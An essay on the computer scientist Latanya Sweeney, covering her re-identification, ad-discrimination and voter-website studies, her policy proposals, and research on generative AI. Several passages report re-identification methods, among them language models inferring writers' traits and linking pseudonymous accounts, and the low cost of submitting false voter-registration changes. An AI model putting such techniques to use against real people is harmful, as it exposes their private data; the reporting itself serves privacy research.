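# Latanya Sweeney on AI harms, generative AI and regulation

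## Who Sweeney is and the three experiments behind her views, 1997 to 2017

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist who works on data privacy and discrimination by automated systems. In 2001 she became the first Black woman to earn a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She taught at Carnegie Mellon University, served as chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, and held a chair in government and technology at Harvard until 2026, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Latanya Sweeney*. She founded the Data Privacy Lab at Carnegie Mellon in 2001 and the Public Interest Tech Lab at Harvard in 2021. Public interest technology means building, testing or changing technology to benefit the public, not only to make a profit.

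Most of the public argument about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 has concerned generative AI, meaning systems that produce text (large language models), images, audio or video. Sweeney's views on generative AI rest on older work. When she argues about AI, she returns to three experiments, which she has also arranged into three "waves". None involved a generative system. In 1997 she matched a governor's name to an anonymous medical record. In 2012 she counted online ads that hinted at arrests, and in 2016 she and two colleagues examined the websites where Americans update their voter registrations. She told Harvard Kennedy School (2021) that the experiments are "not particularly that complicated". That is true, and their simplicity is a large part of why they were persuasive. Each used material that anyone could buy or look up.

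### The governor's medical record

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees. It had removed names and addresses but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, doubted that this was enough to protect patients' identities. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), she recalls calculating in her head that 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of about 78 years make 56,940 combinations, while an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people. Many residents should therefore have a unique combination.

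To check, she looked for the governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge and whose birth date was public. For $20 she bought the city's voter list, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 registered voters, and matched it to the hospital data on birth date, sex and ZIP code. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, quoted in Barth-Jones (2012), *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and one of the three lived in his ZIP code. Only one hospital record matched. This is called re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record from which someone had removed it, usually by matching the record with another dataset.

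Sweeney estimated in a separate study that the same three fields single out 87 percent of Americans. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* repeats the figure, and people still quote it, but it may be too high. Barth-Jones cites a 2006 estimate of 63 percent by Philippe Golle. Sweeney's own mental arithmetic also suggests a lower figure, since if 25,000 people are distributed at random over 56,940 combinations, about 64 percent of them have a combination no one else shares. Her argument still holds at the lower number because it depends only on the share being large.

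Her technical remedy, which she introduced with the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati in 1998, was k-anonymity. A released dataset has this property if each person's record looks the same as those of at least k−1 others on the fields that could identify them. The publisher gets there by blanking values out or by making them coarser. Here are five invented patients:

| Birth date, sex and ZIP code as collected | The same fields as released | Diagnosis |
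|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1961, F, 02138 | 1961, F, 0213* | Asthma |
| 2 September 1961, F, 02139 | 1961, F, 0213* | Broken wrist |
| 27 November 1961, F, 02138 | 1961, F, 0213* | Depression |
| 30 January 1975, M, 02139 | 1975, M, 0213* | Diabetes |
| 11 June 1975, M, 02138 | 1975, M, 0213* | Diabetes |

With the left-hand column and a voter list, a stranger can name every registered patient whose details no one else shares. With the middle column, the stranger can only narrow a woman down to three rows and a man to two. The smallest group sets the value of k, so this release is 2-anonymous. But both men have diabetes, so anyone who knows that a man born in 1975 is in the data learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. The publisher also has to guess correctly which fields an outsider could look up. Sweeney told Health Data Management that any unique combination appearing in both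 a named and an unnamed dataset is enough to identify someone, and that demographics were simply what she used first. Barth-Jones objects instead that coarsening the data distorts the statistical relationships medical researchers want to study.

Federal officials learned of the Cambridge work while they were writing the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law that governs how doctors, hospitals and insurers share medical information. In its 1999 proposal, the Department of Health and Human Services cited a 1997 MIT study in which birth date and nine-digit ZIP code were enough to identify 97 percent of the people studied. It cited the study again when critics complained that the proposed limits were too strict. Under the rule's "Safe Harbor" provision, in force since April 2003, a publisher of health data may give only the year of birth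 and the first three digits of the ZIP code, and may give those digits only if more than 20,000 people live in the area. Sweeney testified in 2007 that the remaining fields single out about 4 people in 10,000, so by her figures the rule largely prevented the kind of re-identification that had prompted it.

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks people concluded far too much from the case. Weld had collapsed in public at a college commencement in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital took him in, what tests he had and that the diagnosis was influenza. Anyone with those facts could have found his record without a voter list. The list also covered only about 55 percent of the city's population, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code without Sweeney knowing. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that such a list is complete "the myth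 of the perfect population register". From a census count of 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code, he estimates a 62 percent chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday.

That last figure is probably too low, because it treats all 174 men as possible doubles, though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35 percent of the city's adults were unregistered, which would leave about 61 men and raise the chance to about 85 percent. Weld's match was hardly in doubt anyway, since one would expect the governor to be among the state's employees. The objection is stronger when an intruder picks a stranger's name at random from a voter list. The intruder does not know whether that person is in the hospital data, and a lone match may belong to someone missing from the voter list.

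Sweeney responded by doing it again, mostly with people who were not famous. For $50 she bought Washington State's file of hospital stays for 2011, which had 648,384 records and no names. She then collected newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, more than half of them after road accidents, and found 81 people who could have been in the file. She got their birth dates and ZIP codes from public records. Her program accepted a match only if exactly one hospital record fitted the details, and it found one for 35 of the 81, or 43 percent. Another 21 people fitted two or more records, and 25 fitted none. A reporter tried to phone 14 of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records contained potentially sensitive entries, such as venereal disease or drug dependency, that were largely unrelated to the accident in the newspaper. Washington State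 later restricted the detailed version of the file to applicants who pass a review.

Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy One State at a Time* presents this as proof that people don't have to be well known to be easy to identify. That seems right about fame, but newspapers had reported these patients' hospital stays, as they had Weld's, and the Washington file was not covered by HIPAA and gave five-digit ZIP codes and ages in months. Barth-Jones (2013) complained of a "media storm" over the result. For data that meet the HIPAA standard, he relies on a 2011 government test in which experts used commercial data to try to name the patients in about 15,000 records and got two right. Sweeney answers that those experts only repeated her 1997 method on data already redacted to prevent it, so nobody tried the other ways of identifying patients.

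The two of them are partly talking about different data. The rule works well against matching on demographics where it applies, but in 2015 it did not apply to a lot of hospital data. Sweeney counted 33 states that shared or sold such files, and only three of them followed HIPAA's standard in doing so. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a follow-up on data from Maine and Vermont, reports that most states were using some version of that standard by 2018.

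The affair also led Sweeney to think that keeping re-identification methods secret does harm. More than 20 academic publications rejected the Weld work, and an Illinois court sealed the method she had used to re-identify children in a cancer dataset. She contrasts this with encryption, where researchers kept publishing ways to break the leading scheme and others kept building better ones, until banks could rely on the result.

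### Arrest ads and first names

In 2012 a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an ad suggesting that she had an arrest record. She paid the advertiser, Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, and found that it had no arrest record for her. A search for "Kristen Sparrow", for whom the company did list an arrest, brought up no Instant Checkmate ad. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether this was a pattern. The study is an early measurement of algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a group, such as a race or sex, worse than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

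She began with 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier economics studies that had used birth records to find names that parents of one race chose far more often than parents of the other. The Black-associated names included DeShawn, Darnell and Latoya, and the white-associated names included Jill, Emma and Geoffrey. Google's ads responded to full names, so she needed real people. She collected 2,184 full names by searching for each first name with a degree such as "PhD" or "MBA" and by looking it up on a people-search site. The first names predicted race well. Of the photographs she could find, 88 percent of those for Black-associated names showed Black people, and 96 percent of those for white-associated names showed white people. She then searched for every full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, which carried Google ads, and cleared the browser's cookies each time.

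Several companies advertised background checks on searches for these names, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". The table counts Instant Checkmate's ads. For Google, the count also includes wording about a "criminal" history.

| Site | Arrest ads, Black-associated names | Arrest ads, white-associated names | Chi-square test |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) | 14.32, p < 0.001 |
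| google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) | 7.71, p < 0.01 |

The chi-square test compares these counts with those expected if an ad's wording were unrelated to the name. If there were no connection, a gap as wide as the one on Reuters would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Sweeney also applied a standard from US employment law, which treats a practice as suspect when one group's rate of good outcomes is below 80 percent of another's. If a neutral ad counts as the good outcome, the ratio was 77 percent on Reuters and 40 percent on Google.

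The p-values are probably too small. The test treats every ad as an independent observation, but ad wording clustered by first name. Of the ads for Dustin, a white-associated name, 81 percent mentioned arrest, compared with 25 percent for Imani, a Black-associated one. The effective sample is therefore closer to 60 names than to 1,126 ads. But the test also understates the disparity, because it covers only the wording of ads that appeared and not how often they appeared. On Google, 835 full names on the Black list drew 366 Instant Checkmate ads, while 1,349 on the white list drew 66. That difference is much bigger than the one in wording, 92 versus 80 percent.

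Sweeney did not claim to know why this happened. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad for the same search. Google's software showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever version people clicked more. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the arrest wording more often for Black-associated names. Or it might have supplied the same wording for all names, but people clicked "arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black, so the software showed that version more often for those names. She raised a third possibility, that Google's practice of keeping recently used ads in fast storage skewed which ads appeared, and she allowed that the causes might combine.

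Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney on a call in December 2012, with their lawyer present, that they had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, not first names. If that is true, clicks on the ads become a more likely cause of the racial difference, because first names signaled race in her sample. But she had only their word for it. The paper includes no reply from Google, which had partly funded the work with a gift. In the paper, Sweeney thanks Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

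She could not tell from the ads on her screen whether the advertiser or the public was biased, because either bias would have produced the same ads. She would have needed the texts the advertiser submitted, or a record of the clicks and of how the software's weighting of the ads changed over time, and only the two companies had that information.

Researchers can get around this by buying the ads themselves, so that they know exactly what the advertiser asked for. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) used this method on Facebook and found that the platform's own delivery system can skew who sees an ad. Until then, Facebook had told the US housing department, which was suing it, that there was "no evidence" of such a role. The finding makes the click explanation more believable for Google in 2012, but doesn't settle that case because it comes from another company's system seven years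 later.

### The voter-registration websites

Before California's Republican primary in June 2016, someone used voters' personal details to change the party affiliation of voters in Riverside County, possibly hundreds of them, on the state's registration website. Some found out only at the polling place. In *Voter Identity Theft* (2017), Sweeney and two Harvard colleagues, Ji Su Yoo and Jinyan Zang, examined the official voter websites of all 50 states and the District of Columbia to see how far the same thing could go elsewhere. In 35 states and the District, a visitor could submit changes to a registration after supplying personal information that a stranger could obtain. They estimated that submitting false changes for 1 percent of voters across all 36 sites would cost between $10,081 and $24,926, depending on where the data came from.

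The reasoning comes directly from the Weld experiment. These websites accepted facts such as a birth date or an address as proof of identity, as though only the voter knew them, but Sweeney had bought the same facts about Cambridge voters for $20 nearly two decades earlier.

Election officials disputed the conclusion, as CyberScoop reported. The main reason, given in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Statement on Vulnerabilities in Online Voter Registration Systems*, is that local or state officials check a change submitted online before it enters the voter database, and the change triggers a notice by mail. Sweeney and her co-authors had themselves written that such procedures might limit an attack, and they did not try one on real voter rolls. Their dollar figure is therefore the cost of submitting false changes, and nobody measured how many would have been accepted.

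Sweeney has not always made that distinction when speaking. In the 2021 interview she said that $9,000 would "shave off a few percentage points" in each state, a lower cost and a greater effect than the paper estimated. She added that most of the states had still not fixed the weakness.

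## What she asked of companies and government before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2022

The design of a data release had made it possible for a stranger to look up a governor's diagnosis, and the design of a website had made it possible for one to change a voter's address. No legislature had voted to allow either. By 2019 Sweeney had generalized from this to claim that the people who design technology are in effect making policy. She uses the word "technocracy", which usually means government by technical experts, for a society in which the design of technology, rather than elected lawmakers, sets the rules people live by.

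### The camcorder and the phone

Her usual example is a Sony camcorder, released in 1984, that recorded sound and picture together and had no mute button. As she told the Ford Foundation, which later funded her lab, American law let people photograph anyone in public but required consent to record a conversation, so using the camera normally could be a crime. A Pennsylvania woman strapped one to her child to record abuse on a school bus, and police arrested her for illegal wiretapping. In Ms. Magazine's *Tech Pioneer Latanya Sweeney's Advice to Her Younger Self*, from September 2019, she adds a bystander in Boston who faced a similar charge after filming an arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union fought that case, she says, and won the right to record police at work. By her account, Pennsylvania now requires cameras on school buses, but smartphones still have no mute button for video because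 manufacturers copy designs that sell.

Sweeney overstated when she told the foundation, "There were no laws or debates about it," since in her own telling a court ruled and a legislature passed a law. The weaker claim that Sony decided what would be normal and lawmakers adjusted afterwards is easier to defend than the claim that design replaced lawmaking. Her summary of the law is also too simple. Federal law and most states let people record conversations they take part in, but Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, where the two cases arose, are among the minority that require everyone's consent.

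At the Federal Trade Commission in 2014, Sweeney worked on the identifier that phones constantly broadcast so that they can quickly join familiar Wi-Fi networks. A shop with three receivers can use this signal to locate a phone, and so learn what its owner lingers over and whether they went to the register. The commission was considering whether shoppers should have to opt in to this tracking or be able to opt out. Sweeney and her colleagues instead considered redesigning the phone. It could keep changing its identifier, as Apple's phones now do, or have a button that puts it straight into airplane mode. She uses the term "technology-society clash" for conflicts like this one, between what a design allows and what a society's laws or values require.

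Sweeney told the Ford Foundation that a mute button is easy to add at the design stage and hard to add once millions of units have shipped. The iPhone is a partial exception. Software can be altered after the sale, so Apple was able to make its change when iPhones were already common, but shoppers had to wait until Apple chose to do it.

### Three waves, and who has the power

Sweeney gave the fullest statement of her views from before ChatGPT in an autumn 2021 interview with PolicyCast, Harvard Kennedy School's podcast. She grouped her experiments into waves, first on privacy, then on algorithmic fairness, then on elections. In the second wave she included the work of Joy Buolamwini at MIT, who showed that face recognition software did badly on darker-skinned people, and worst on darker-skinned women. Sweeney concluded that "every democratic value" is now "up for grabs by what technology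 design allows or doesn't allow", a line she had used in 2019.

Three cases can't establish that about every value. They are also odd evidence for a complaint about technology companies, because only the one about ads involved such a company. A state agency released the Massachusetts hospital data, and state governments ran the voter websites.

When asked what scared her most, Sweeney named government. She said that as the country became more polarized, officials could turn personal data into a weapon, and she mentioned Nazi Germany. Her next fear was online impersonation, followed by disinformation. She connected the value of privacy to her great-grandfather, who lived in the South under Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation. Many of his rules for surviving were based on the benefits of anonymity in a hostile society. When the host suggested that privacy still protects people outside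 the privileged majority, she replied that everyone is now in her great-grandfather's position, whatever their race or income, and that "the privileged are the big tech companies themselves", the only ones really in control.

Her claim that the companies alone are in control is hard to reconcile with her claim that government is the greatest danger. The two could fit together if companies collect the data and governments then take it, though she didn't say this in the interview. Her remark about race is also hard to reconcile with her own ad study, in which the harm depended on how Black a name sounded.

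Her fear of government looks better founded now than it may have in 2021. The Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in April that the US Justice Department was suing 29 states, both Republican and Democratic, for refusing to hand over voter data. Ohio had released its data, which the chair of the state's Democratic Party called "an egregious abuse of power". Defenders say federal law entitles the attorney general to inspect voter rolls and check that states obey the law. The government would need such records before it could carry out the kind of persecution she had in mind, though demanding them does not yet amount to that.

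### Whether the arrest ads were illegal

In the same interview, Sweeney said of the arrest-record ads, "that's illegal. That's a violation of the Civil Rights Act." Her 2013 paper, which left the cause of the disparity open, doesn't support so firm a claim. The 80 percent standard she applied is a rule of thumb that federal agencies use for hiring and promotion, not for ads beside search results.

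The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination only in particular settings, such as employment, hotels and restaurants, and programs that receive federal money. An ad for background checks doesn't fit easily into any of these. If an employer saw the ad and turned down an applicant called DeShawn because of it, the act might apply to the employer. A law from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, but a plaintiff has to prove intent, and Sweeney's data could not show intent.

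Google would also have had a defense under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people publish on them. Sweeney discussed the law in December 2021 on Future Hindsight, a podcast about civic life. The summary of the episode, *Technocracy and the Social Contract* (2021), includes the argument that platforms are not neutral because they decide which ads to show and which posts to promote. The arrest ads illustrate this well. But this is mainly an argument for changing the law, and it implies that the existing law protected the platforms.

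Sweeney's larger thesis is that design creates situations lawmakers never considered, so a gap in the law arguably fits it better than a plain violation would.

### Stakeholder design and warranties

Her first remedy, stakeholder design, is a method she teaches for finding a product's likely social harms while it is still being designed. In the interview she described the aim more than the procedure, but applied to the Wi-Fi problem, it would work roughly as follows. Before releasing the phone, its designers would ask whom the constant signal affects and what else someone could do with it. They would notice that shops could track people, look for a design that still connects quickly but reveals less, and find the changing identifier. The company would then promise the public that the phone will not broadcast a fixed identifier.

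Sweeney's second remedy was for companies to give warranties against social harm, as they do against ordinary defects. A company would promise that its product will not have a particular privacy problem. She thought regulation might eventually take this form.

She said such care was lacking partly because nobody teaches it to developers or their managers, but more because they lack the motivation. She told the Ford Foundation that a team struggling to make voice recognition work doesn't want to deal with society's constraints as well. Websites go live, and their makers fix them while people are using them. She asked for a "momentary pause" to consider what could go wrong.

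The comparison with a product warranty has a weak point, because Sweeney did not say who would check a privacy warranty or what a company would owe for breaking one. Someone who buys a toaster can tell when it fails, and the seller then owes a repair or a refund. A privacy warranty would still be of some use, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a specific promise is easier to hold a company to than a vague one.

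### Why she looked to the market

Sweeney expected more from competition than from law. She said in 2021 that government is not "proactive on these slow burning problems", and gave climate change as another example. She thought technology moved too quickly to wait for "some policy panacea". People should still fight for better policy, in her view, but the biggest change had to come in the marketplace, with companies guaranteeing that their products fit society and customers "voting with their wallets". She said people had simply enjoyed new technology a decade or two earlier, whereas her students in their twenties found some of it creepy. Apple was already selling itself as the privacy company. She did not emphasize government setting goals until later.

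Her own career is mixed evidence on this. By her figures, the federal health privacy rule largely worked, but it took effect six years after her experiment.

Her lab's contribution to the market was MyDataCan, which gives people a copy of the data that apps hold on them. *Wearables and Data Privacy* (Yoo, 2018), a working paper from her Data Privacy Lab, had already proposed it as a way for Americans to regain control of health and fitness data. Participating apps put a copy of the user's information into private storage, according to MyDataCan's website. The user can view the copy, delete it, share it with another app, or encrypt it with a passphrase that the platform doesn't keep. According to MyDataCan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers have to apply to a governance committee and may exchange only the data they agreed on.

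Harvard Gazette's *Humanizing technology* (2021) describes MyDataCan as taking control of personal data from technology companies. That seems too strong, because Sweeney herself spoke of a copy, and deleting a copy leaves the original intact. Companies also have to volunteer, and they have less reason to if they have something to hide. In 2021 she said the project had "a lot of traction" but that time would tell whether it became a market solution. The apps MyDataCan lists on a page last dated 2025 include the lab's own voter monitor, an archive of internal Facebook documents and a program to get people at Harvard to exercise more. These university projects don't amount to a new direction for the industry.

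The obvious objection to relying on customers is that they can't see what they are choosing between, as Sweeney's own research shows. In *Who Knows What About Me?* (2015), whose abstract the privacy blogger Dissent reposted, she and four colleagues surveyed what 110 popular free apps were sending to other companies. To find out, they had to use a proxy to record the phones' traffic, including the encrypted part. In the interview, she recalled listing with her 13-year-old son everyone who could know that he had visited one website. They got past 100, and he had had no idea that so many could know.

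Customers may also have no alternative product. Sweeney conceded this when she spoke of harms that aren't part of her choice as a buyer "because this is the only product that does this". Often the person harmed isn't a customer. The people whose names drew arrest ads had bought nothing from Instant Checkmate, and a stranger can be recorded on the soundtrack of someone else's camcorder.

Her proposals address the first of these difficulties best. Experiments like hers reveal hidden harms, MyDataCan shows people some of the data an app has about them, and a warranty would put the difference between two products on the label. The proposals help less where there is only one product, though a public scandal can shame even a monopolist. Only the warranty offers much to people who never bought the product, and only if someone other than the buyer can enforce it.

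### Congress, VoteFlare and the lab

Voters can't choose another registration website either, but in this case Sweeney did go to government. On June 25, 2019 she testified about her voter-registration study to two subcommittees of the House science committee. In a written statement dated the day before, Sweeney (2019) asked Congress to help states adopt two safeguards. The first was to require a code printed on the voter's driver's license. Texas, which required it, was the most expensive state to attack, at $3,059 compared with $1 for Alaska, because data brokers didn't sell the code. The second was to use newer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated visitors. Eleven of the 36 sites had a CAPTCHA, but a program could solve all of them. She also asked for money for research on detecting unusual patterns of changes in voter data, and disclosed that her team had begun such work.

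These are modest requests for technical help and research money, and they include no new duties for technology companies. She described the danger in stronger terms. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing transcript *Election Security* (2020), she says that hundreds of Republicans in Riverside County got the wrong ballot in 2016. The county's registrar counted two complaints among roughly 900,000 voters, according to Governing's *Election Tech Monitors Voter Records, Helps Secure Midterms*.

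With the websites mostly unrepaired, her students built a warning system called VoteFlare. The Harvard Crimson (2020) reported that it began in her spring 2020 course "Tech Science to Save the World". It opened to Georgia voters that December, before two Senate runoffs. VoteFlare checks official records and alerts people by text, email or phone if their registration changes. Sweeney compares it to credit monitoring. One of its developers told Axios (*New tool watches for voter purges ahead of Georgia runoffs*, 2020) that Georgia voters in both parties distrusted the officials in charge. The Shorenstein Center reported that several thousand people signed up. The team took VoteFlare to Texas for the March 2022 primary and hoped to cover 48 states by that year's general election.

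Sweeney called VoteFlare "very effective", based on emails from users who felt less anxious. It can reveal a false change but not prevent one, and it can be no faster than the state's data. Ohio, for example, releases its voter file weekly.

The course also led to the Public Interest Tech Lab, which opened at Harvard Kennedy School in June 2021 with $3 million from the Ford Foundation. Sweeney's students tackled five problems a year, and she told the Harvard Gazette that they were "leaving more problems unsolved than we could address". The lab was meant to spread the method to scholars and students elsewhere, partly by letting social scientists take apart technology they had treated as a black box.

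In 2024 Sweeney and Josh Visnaw, VoteFlare's project manager, used it in a study, texting voters in Rhode Island and Ohio whose registrations were inactive or due for removal. They got the Ohio phone numbers from data brokers, the industry whose data had made it so cheap to impersonate voters. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* reports that in Rhode Island about 10 percent of those who got the message updated their registration, compared with 9 percent of those who didn't. In Ohio it was 5 percent compared with 4. Their ethics board did not let them withhold the text from a random control group, so they compared recipients with people who had no usable mobile number, and that difference between the groups could easily explain a one-point gap.

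Two further studies, also published in April 2025, examined removals from Ohio's rolls. In *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw estimate that officials wrongly removed 1 to 1.5 percent of the 158,857 registrations that the state had announced it would delete. They counted people who later reappeared on the rolls under the same name and address, so the figure leaves out anyone who never noticed their removal.

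The other study is more contentious. Federal law forbids systematic removals from the voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. In *A Systematic Review of the 109,119 Voter Registration Drops in Ohio*, Sweeney looked for a lawful reason for each registration that disappeared in that period in 2024. She found one for 87 percent, mostly people who had re-registered or were on the roll twice, and none for 14,539. The second figure is probably too high, because she identified deaths by searching online for obituaries, and her method would not identify people who moved to another state and asked Ohio to remove them, which is lawful. According to a news report reposted by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce (2025), the Ohio secretary of state's office dismissed the research, but its spokesman did not explain the missing registrations.

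## Her first responses to generative AI: trust, elections and privacy, 2023 to 2024

By the summer of 2023, Sweeney was helping to decide how Harvard would use ChatGPT and similar systems. She and Scott Jordan, the dean of administration and finance, co-chaired a working group on AI for the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. "AI is a game changer," she says in Harvard Magazine's *Applying AI*, and for her the question was how.

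### A sandbox instead of a rulebook

The faculty had asked the group to recommend investments and changes in policy, but Sweeney said it would give people support and a safe way to try the technology rather than write a report full of rules. Harvard's IT staff built a "sandbox" where people could use seven language models without their uploads becoming training data for the models. The university also licensed a privacy-protected version of ChatGPT-4. Professors set the rules for their own courses, which ranged from outright bans to encouragement.

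She had taken a similar approach to phone tracking at the Federal Trade Commission, changing the tool and not just telling people how to behave around it. The sandbox also improves on her earlier hope that customers would influence companies through what they bought, because a university buying for thousands of people can ask for privacy terms that a single customer can't.

Sweeney thought it telling that two leading journals had taken opposite and extreme positions. *Science* treated a manuscript prepared with ChatGPT as misconduct, while *Nature* accepted one if the authors acknowledged the tool. But *Science* had loosened its ban in November 2023, a few months before the magazine printed her remark. The change lends some support to her decision not to write a rulebook in the first year.

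The sandbox protects what people type into a model, but not what they have already published. Language models have made re-identification, Sweeney's old subject, much more serious for that published material. She found Governor Weld using a birth date, a sex and a ZIP code. Publishers who knew her method therefore knew which columns to blank out, but a forum post or an interview has no columns to remove.

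Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave language models comments that people had written on Reddit and asked for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. Such facts greatly narrow down who the writer could be, but they don't give a name. In 2026 Tianshi Li went further, using ordinary AI tools on 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li traced six of the interviews to particular published works, and so to their authors.

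The largest test is *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen and colleagues. They tried to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people, using only what the people had written. In their best result, they found 68 percent of the correct matches, and 90 percent of the matches they made were correct. For 1,000 people, this would mean naming about 680 correctly and about 75 wrongly. The best method without a language model found almost no matches at the same level of accuracy.

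There are two reasons to discount the figure somewhat. To check the model's answers, the researchers relied partly on people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and hid those links from the model. Such people are probably less guarded than someone trying to stay anonymous. Barth-Jones's complaint about the Weld case also applies, because an intruder usually can't be sure that the person is in the second dataset. But text looks harder to protect than hospital files were. A publisher can replace a birth date with a birth year and still have useful data, while a paragraph made vague enough to fit many writers may no longer be worth reading.

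Sweeney did not run these experiments, and the researchers did not set out to test her ideas. Her own remarks about generative AI in 2023 and 2024 were more often about truth.

### A third industrial revolution

One of Sweeney's earliest responses to generative AI is a joke in a September 2023 trailer for the new season of On Being, a podcast and radio program hosted by Krista Tippett. When Tippett suggests that AI might at least get people talking about the nature of truth, Sweeney laughs and replies, "That would be an accomplishment, right?"

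The full interview came out on October 26, according to the listing for On Being's *Latanya Sweeney — On Shaping Technology to Human Purpose* (2023), but the trailer means that On Being had recorded at least part of it by mid-September. In the program's summary, which also appears in On Being's *Intelligence. Embodied*, Sweeney finds generative AI equally exciting and alarming, and insists that people don't have to accept the harms of digital technology to get its benefits. The wording is the producers', but she had already made the second point about the camcorder and the phone.

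That October she moderated a Harvard panel on AI and democracy, with Miriam Vogel, a former White House official, and Sharad Goel, a professor of public policy. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* reports that she called the moment a possible "third industrial revolution".

She explained the phrase more fully in March 2026, in a debate hosted by Neil deGrasse Tyson, who asked her whether technology can simply go its own way. In the transcript, on the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) page, she says that the second revolution brought cars, electricity and paper tissues, and that the third, which many people date to the semiconductor in the 1950s, has produced "revolutions within a revolution". Society had decades to adjust to cars, but technology now changes in months while policy takes years, and she thinks this mismatch calls for a different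 approach. The Dartmouth Review's *Latanya Sweeney on the Technocracy* records a similar argument from a talk at Dartmouth College, where she pointed out that a company can change its software for billions of people at once.

By this dating, generative AI is a late part of a revolution that began before she was born, which makes it easier to see why she turned to her existing ideas. The dating also makes the comparison less informative about generative AI in particular, since everything she says about speed would apply to a social media app.

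The contrast in speed is broadly right. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Congress didn't pass a general car safety law until 1966. But policy can be much faster when an old law fits. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Less than three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covered voices made with AI. So the mismatch is worst, and her idea of a technology-society clash most useful, when a technology does something that no existing law comes close to covering.

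### Can a chatbot check facts?

Goel suggested at the panel that ChatGPT might counter misinformation by checking facts in real time. Sweeney disagreed. She said generative AI consistently produces "vile" and "racist" statements, and added, "What it thinks are facts are problematic."

These two complaints are separate, since an offensive model can be accurate, and training it to stop insulting people does not by itself make it truthful. Only the second complaint, about accuracy, bears on fact-checking. Later experiments lend some support to both.

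Costello and colleagues, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and rated more than 99 percent true. These results are close to what Goel had hoped for.

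DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines together with ChatGPT's verdicts. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

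One likely reason for the difference is that conspiracy theories are old and people have debunked them at length, so a model has plenty of good material to draw on. A headline from this morning is harder to check. Sweeney's objection is therefore stronger for breaking news, which "real-time" checking would mostly involve, than as a general claim about what models take for facts. She returned to the truthfulness of language models in 2025.

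### The election that AI did not decide

Nancy Gibbs, introducing the panelists, predicted that 2024 would be remembered as the first AI election. The panelists expected trouble that year, and all of them worried that faked recordings of politicians could spread instantly. Goel feared that people would "just give up" and distrust every source, and said he would shut the technology down if he could. Sweeney said that a campaign could, in theory, tailor its misinformation to each voter to make it as persuasive as possible.

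Reviews of that year found that generative AI influenced elections much less than people had feared. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that it mattered less than older influences, above all politicians' willingness to lie. Their main reason is that persuading voters is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Americans also spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections, so any new message has a lot of competition for attention. Simon and Altay acknowledge that they were skeptical before the elections too, but they rely on a long line of research unrelated to AI.

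Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, both at Harvard, came to a similar view. In *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier calls incidents like the fake Biden call significant, but says they don't seem to have decided any election the two know of. They found campaigns using AI for more ordinary work, such as canvassing and writing leaflets. People may not need AI to make effective fakes. An Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) podcast episode with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that "cheapfakes", crude edits that anyone can make, shore up political support at least as well as deepfakes.

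This evidence does not quite refute Sweeney, who had described what campaigns could do without predicting that they would do it in 2024. Most of it also concerns broadcast messages, whereas a chatbot can reply. By the end of 2025, researchers had tested conversations with chatbots directly.

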